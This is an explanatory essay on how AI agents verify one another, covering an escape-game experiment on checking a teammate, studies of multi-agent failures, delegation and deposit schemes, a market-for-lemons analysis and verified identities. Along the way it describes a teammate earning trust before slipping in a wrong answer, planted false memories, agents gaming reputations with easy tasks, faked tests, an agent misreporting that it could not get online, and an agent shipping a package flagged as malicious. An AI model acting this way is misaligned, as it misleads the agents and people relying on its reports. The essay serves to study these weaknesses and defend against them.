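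Two failures in a row had a more lasting effect than two spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D over the rest of the series if D had failed in the first and second games, but 24% if D had failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An agent that only counted results would treat the two cases alike. The beta estimate of D's reliability, for example, is 77% after nine right answers and two wrong ones in any order. An agent that gave recent results more weight would be more suspicious when the second failure came later. Chen suggests that the models remember D's record as a short story, in which two failures together become "D is unreliable".

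Whether the failures came in a row or spread out changed where Opus and Sonnet aimed their checks, but hardly changed how many they made. Opus averaged 2.23 checks per game after two early failures in a row and 2.27 when the failures were spread out, and Sonnet averaged 2.13 and 2.11. In the last three games, Opus also aimed more of its checks at D if the two failures had come at the very start (55%) than if D had first been right three times (39%). GPT-5.1 did the opposite, aiming 82% of its checks at D after failures at the start and 92% after failures that followed a good record.

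### Why the game rewarded light checking

GPT-5.1 scored highest under every pattern of failure, from 3.80 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. In the games with an unreliable D, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because of a wrong password. Among the other models, 68–83% of deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

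The rules make checking expensive. Suppose all four agents are alive, one of them is ready to volunteer, and nobody else is. If the password has a probability e of being wrong, volunteering at once is worth 4(1 − e) coins on average. If the agent checks D's sum first, it spends a coin and has a one in four chance of dying before the next round, so it can expect at most

0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if e is above about 44%. D was never wrong in more than three games out of 11, though it might seem unreliable enough to check just after two or three failures in a row.

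An agent can also score well in the game by checking little, even without a good reason to. When D was reliable, GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.44 coins, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08), because it checked less than they did from the start, though it showed little sign of learning to trust anyone.

The same behaviour could be disastrous under different rules. If waiting were safe, a check would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong password was above 25%. If a wrong password also cost the volunteer 100 coins, that threshold would fall to about 1%. The footbridge is closer to the last case, because a collapse is far worse than having to do another check, and the builder can usually wait.

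The experiment also made trust safer than it might be elsewhere, because D followed a script and couldn't exploit its teammates. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 checked D's sum only about once in 17 games. A teammate that wanted to cheat could give ten right answers and then a wrong one, and GPT-5.1 would be unlikely to check it in time.

Chen acknowledges that the study used a fixed script, small samples and a single set of payoffs. The sums had only one- and two-digit numbers, so a check nearly always gave a clear answer, but a review of a contract or a bridge design may not. The results are good evidence that some models adjust their checking to a teammate's record, and that constant checking can be harmful when delay is dangerous. They are not a reason to prefer GPT-5.1 as a checker, but a company could use Chen's method to choose a model by replacing the sums and coins with its own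 tasks and costs.

### Missing and faulty checks

The rules of the escape game told agents that they could check, but in most other work an agent has to think of checking or its designers have to build it in. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators examined the records of 150 runs by teams of language-model agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and faults in verifying the result. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then helped to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

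Between a fifth and a quarter of the failures were in verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share as 21.3%, apparently from an earlier version of the taxonomy. A later figure is 23.5%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the same total, with 9.1% for incorrect checks and 8.2% for missing or incomplete checks. That leaves 6.2% for the remaining type, in which agents stop too early.

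These percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how many errors the agents' checks missed. Better checks might also have caught some of the failures in the other two groups. When the researchers added a high-level verification step to ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together, its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also compared failed and successful runs by agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect checks were a strong sign of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones.

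Without a check, people may not notice a failure. In tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures produced no error message, only a plausible but unusable answer. Other language models could not diagnose the failures reliably, because they disagreed about the causes.

Adding checkers can also make matters worse. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which agents searched for proofs of unsolved problems and a panel of models had to approve each proof unanimously. The system counted a checker's failure to run properly as a rejection. If five such checkers each failed independently 10% of the time, the panel would reject 41% of correct proofs for this reason alone. Faulty verdicts also entered the agents' shared memory, where they could mislead later attempts. An attacker can do the same damage by planting false memories.

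### Accepting a teammate's false claim

An agent that knows less than a teammate may still have enough information to doubt what the teammate says. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own files and could reach the others only by sending messages. The models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, were newer than those in the escape game. Agents sometimes redid calculations, but the researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

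In one case, a platform's agent had to decide who should get $428 after a disputed delivery. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent gave a different tracking number and claimed that the destination postcode matched the order. The platform's agent noticed that the tracking numbers conflicted, but accepted the postcode claim and held the money. The seller's own record showed a different postcode, which would have entitled the buyer to a refund.

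An honest mistake can spread in the same way. In another task, only one agent had access to the web. When its usual browsing tool failed, it told its teammate it couldn't get online, though it hadn't tried its other way of doing so. The team never found the answer.

Agents also failed to act on problems they had found. A merchant claimed to be out of the tent a shopper's agent wanted, though it had 40 in stock. The agent pointed out that a public warehouse record contradicted this claim, but still gave up on the purchase. In a software release, one agent flagged a package as malicious, but the agent in charge shipped it. As with Gujarat's auditors, accurate checks achieved nothing because nobody with the authority to act on them did so.

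Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on software to search the records, so they may have missed some checks. They also don't claim to show how often each kind of failure happens. Many of the agents had no direct access to the source of a claim, but they could have asked to see the evidence, as the platform's agent could have asked for the seller's record.

Arranging agents in a sequence or a debate doesn't ensure that they check one another well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a failure of each arrangement on forecasting questions. In the sequence, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the debate, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

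These agents failed to check, while agents in the escape game were ready to, but the two findings are compatible. Agents in the game were told that they could check, what they would give up by checking, and that a wrong answer could be fatal. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, factual checks happened only when the system enforced them, for example with a program that compared two results and reported a failure if they differed too much. A designer who wants agents to check one another should therefore make the check a required step and decide in advance what happens if it fails.

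### Building checks into delegation

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, make a similar recommendation for agents that hand work to other agents. Before delegating a task, an agent should decide how it will verify the result. If it can't, it should divide the task into smaller ones until it can verify each part. They describe four kinds of verification:

- **Direct inspection:** the delegating agent examines the result itself, for example by running tests on a piece of code.
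- **Third-party audit:** a trusted person or specialist agent examines it.
- **Cryptographic proof:** the worker proves that a particular program produced the result.
- **Consensus:** several agents judge the result, and those who agree with the majority receive a reward.

Rewarding judges for agreeing with each other is risky when agents tend to make the same mistakes. If two of three judges miss an error, the one that finds it loses the reward. Judges who expect this have a reason to report what they think the others will say.

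Agents can also delegate part of a task they have been given. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. C does its part and sends the result to B.
2. B checks the result and signs a statement that C met the specification.
3. B finishes the task and sends it to A, along with the signed statements.
4. A checks B's own work, and uses the statements to check that B verified C's.

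A never deals with C directly. If C's mistake harms A, A can claim compensation from B, and B can claim it from C.

The fourth step gives A only weak assurance, because B's attestation carries a valid signature whether B checked C's work carefully or signed without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's methods, but A would then have to trust the certifier. A could also pay for spot checks of C's results.

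A deposit gives A some extra protection. B puts it down before starting, and the system assumes the work is correct unless A challenges it within a set period. A panel settles disputes that software can't. If A finds an error after the period ends, B's reputation suffers but B keeps its deposit. Like the checking firm's promise to pay for failed bridges, the deposit works best when faults show up quickly.

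Long chains also make it hard to say who is responsible. The proposed remedy is a *liability firebreak*, a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent with little money could accept the liability and be unable to pay, so the firebreak would also need insurance or a large deposit.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it in a working system. Cryptographic proofs and third-party audits have track records elsewhere, but these don't show how well the framework's parts would work together or whether agents would follow its procedure.

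### A market for lemons

A first has to choose B. Agents often find each other through descriptions that they or their owners wrote. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Mittal points out that an MCP tool description or an A2A card describes how to make a request, but has no field for how often the answer is right, what evidence supports the claim or when someone last tested it.

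Mittal compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose clients would pay £10 for a job by a reliable agent and £6 for a job by an unreliable one. If they can't tell the two apart and half the agents are reliable, they might pay everyone £8. A provider then gets £8 whether or not it spends £1 per job to make its agent reliable, so it is better off saving the £1. When every provider does this, all the agents are unreliable and the price falls to £6.

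A test can prevent the collapse if it costs more to pass for an agent that lacks the skill. Let g be the extra income from appearing reliable, h the cost of passing for a reliable agent's provider, and h + c the cost for an unreliable one's. Mittal proves that clients can tell the two apart in a stable market if and only if

h ≤ g and c > g − h

The first condition makes the test worthwhile for a reliable provider, and the second makes faking it unprofitable. In the example, g is £4. If the test costs a reliable provider £1 per job, faking it must cost at least £3 more.

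Reputation can supply some of this cost. If clients have a probability p of exposing a fake in each period, and a provider values income in the next period at a fraction δ of income now, Mittal estimates its expected future loss as

δ/(1 − δ) × p × g

With p at 10% and δ at 90%, this is £3.60, which is enough on its own to deter a fake. But a provider that can return under a new name loses much less.

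Mittal proposes that agents publish their success rates with the evidence behind them, and that clients test them with jobs whose answers they already know. Such tests can be quite effective. An agent that is right 92% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least nine out of ten test jobs right, while one that is right 55% of the time has a 2% chance. An independent tester could also publish a signed record of its tests, so clients needn't all repeat them. Anyone who doubted the tester could rerun some of the tests, though this wouldn't reveal whether the tester had chosen easy ones.

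The theorem assumes that providers know whether their agents are reliable and decide whether to pretend, which leaves a gap that matters for language models. Mittal's main concern is the agent that is sincerely confident but wrong. The threat of losing money won't deter a provider that believes its own claims, so the agent has to be caught by failing the test.

Mittal tested the theory only in the simulation described earlier, which involved no language models. When clients believed every claim, almost all providers stopped paying for reliability within a few rounds, and the average success rate fell to about 55%. When faking a test cost 1.5 times the gain from doing so, 58% of providers paid to be reliable, and clients got correct results about 92% of the time. It is unknown whether faking real tests could be made expensive enough to deter providers.

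### What a verified identity proves

A reputation is useful only if clients can tell whose it is. *Decentralised identifiers* are names that an agent or its owner can create without a central registry and link to a cryptographic key, which the agent uses to sign its messages. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about the holder of such a name, for example that a company has tested the agent on legal translation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents use both, and that a client issue a credential each time an agent completes a task.

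The recipient of a credential can check that the issuer signed it, that nobody has altered it and that the agent presenting it holds the right key. These checks protect against impostors and forged references, but they do not test the agent's work. Careful and careless checkers can both have valid identities, so verifying an agent's identity gives no evidence of which kind it is.

A long list of genuine credentials can be weak evidence of how well an agent checks. Suppose an agent approves 200 documents without reading them, and 20 of them contain a serious error. If clients notice only one error in 20 before they issue credentials, the agent will collect 199 good credentials. An agent that caught 90% of the errors would collect 200, or perhaps 199. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

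A company could also replace the model behind a well-known agent with a cheaper one and keep the same name and key, so that the new model inherits a reputation based on the old one's work. Mittal recommends discarding old evidence and testing the agent again after every version change, but the client can do this only if it knows about the change.

Secure hardware could help agents check one another, because a chip with a hidden key can sign a statement that a genuine device has loaded a particular piece of software. *Scaling Trust*, a programme proposal from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would support such hardware and new cryptographic methods. The programme focuses on how agents can deal safely with others that have different aims, and mostly leaves making agents capable and loyal to their users to other researchers. ARIA thinks progress on coordination is possible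 even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

The proposal has three parts:

- an *Arena*, in which teams compete for prizes worth millions of pounds in total by testing agents against one another;
- free *tools* that anyone can use to help agents coordinate securely;
- *fundamental research* into the theory and into new security methods.

The suggested challenges include unforgeable logs of robots' actions and a negotiation in which two agents share secrets through hardware guaranteed to erase those secrets if the deal falls through. ARIA notes that secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It therefore suggests hardware for low-stakes dealings, and cryptography where the stakes are high and the computation is small or can be slow. These are still only plans in an early version of the proposal.

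Hardware of this kind addresses one of the three things a builder has to take on trust, which is whether the check took place. If the checker is a program, the chip could show that this exact program ran on this design, but not that the program detects errors. For that, the builder would still need a record of how many planted errors the same version had caught on designs as difficult as his own.
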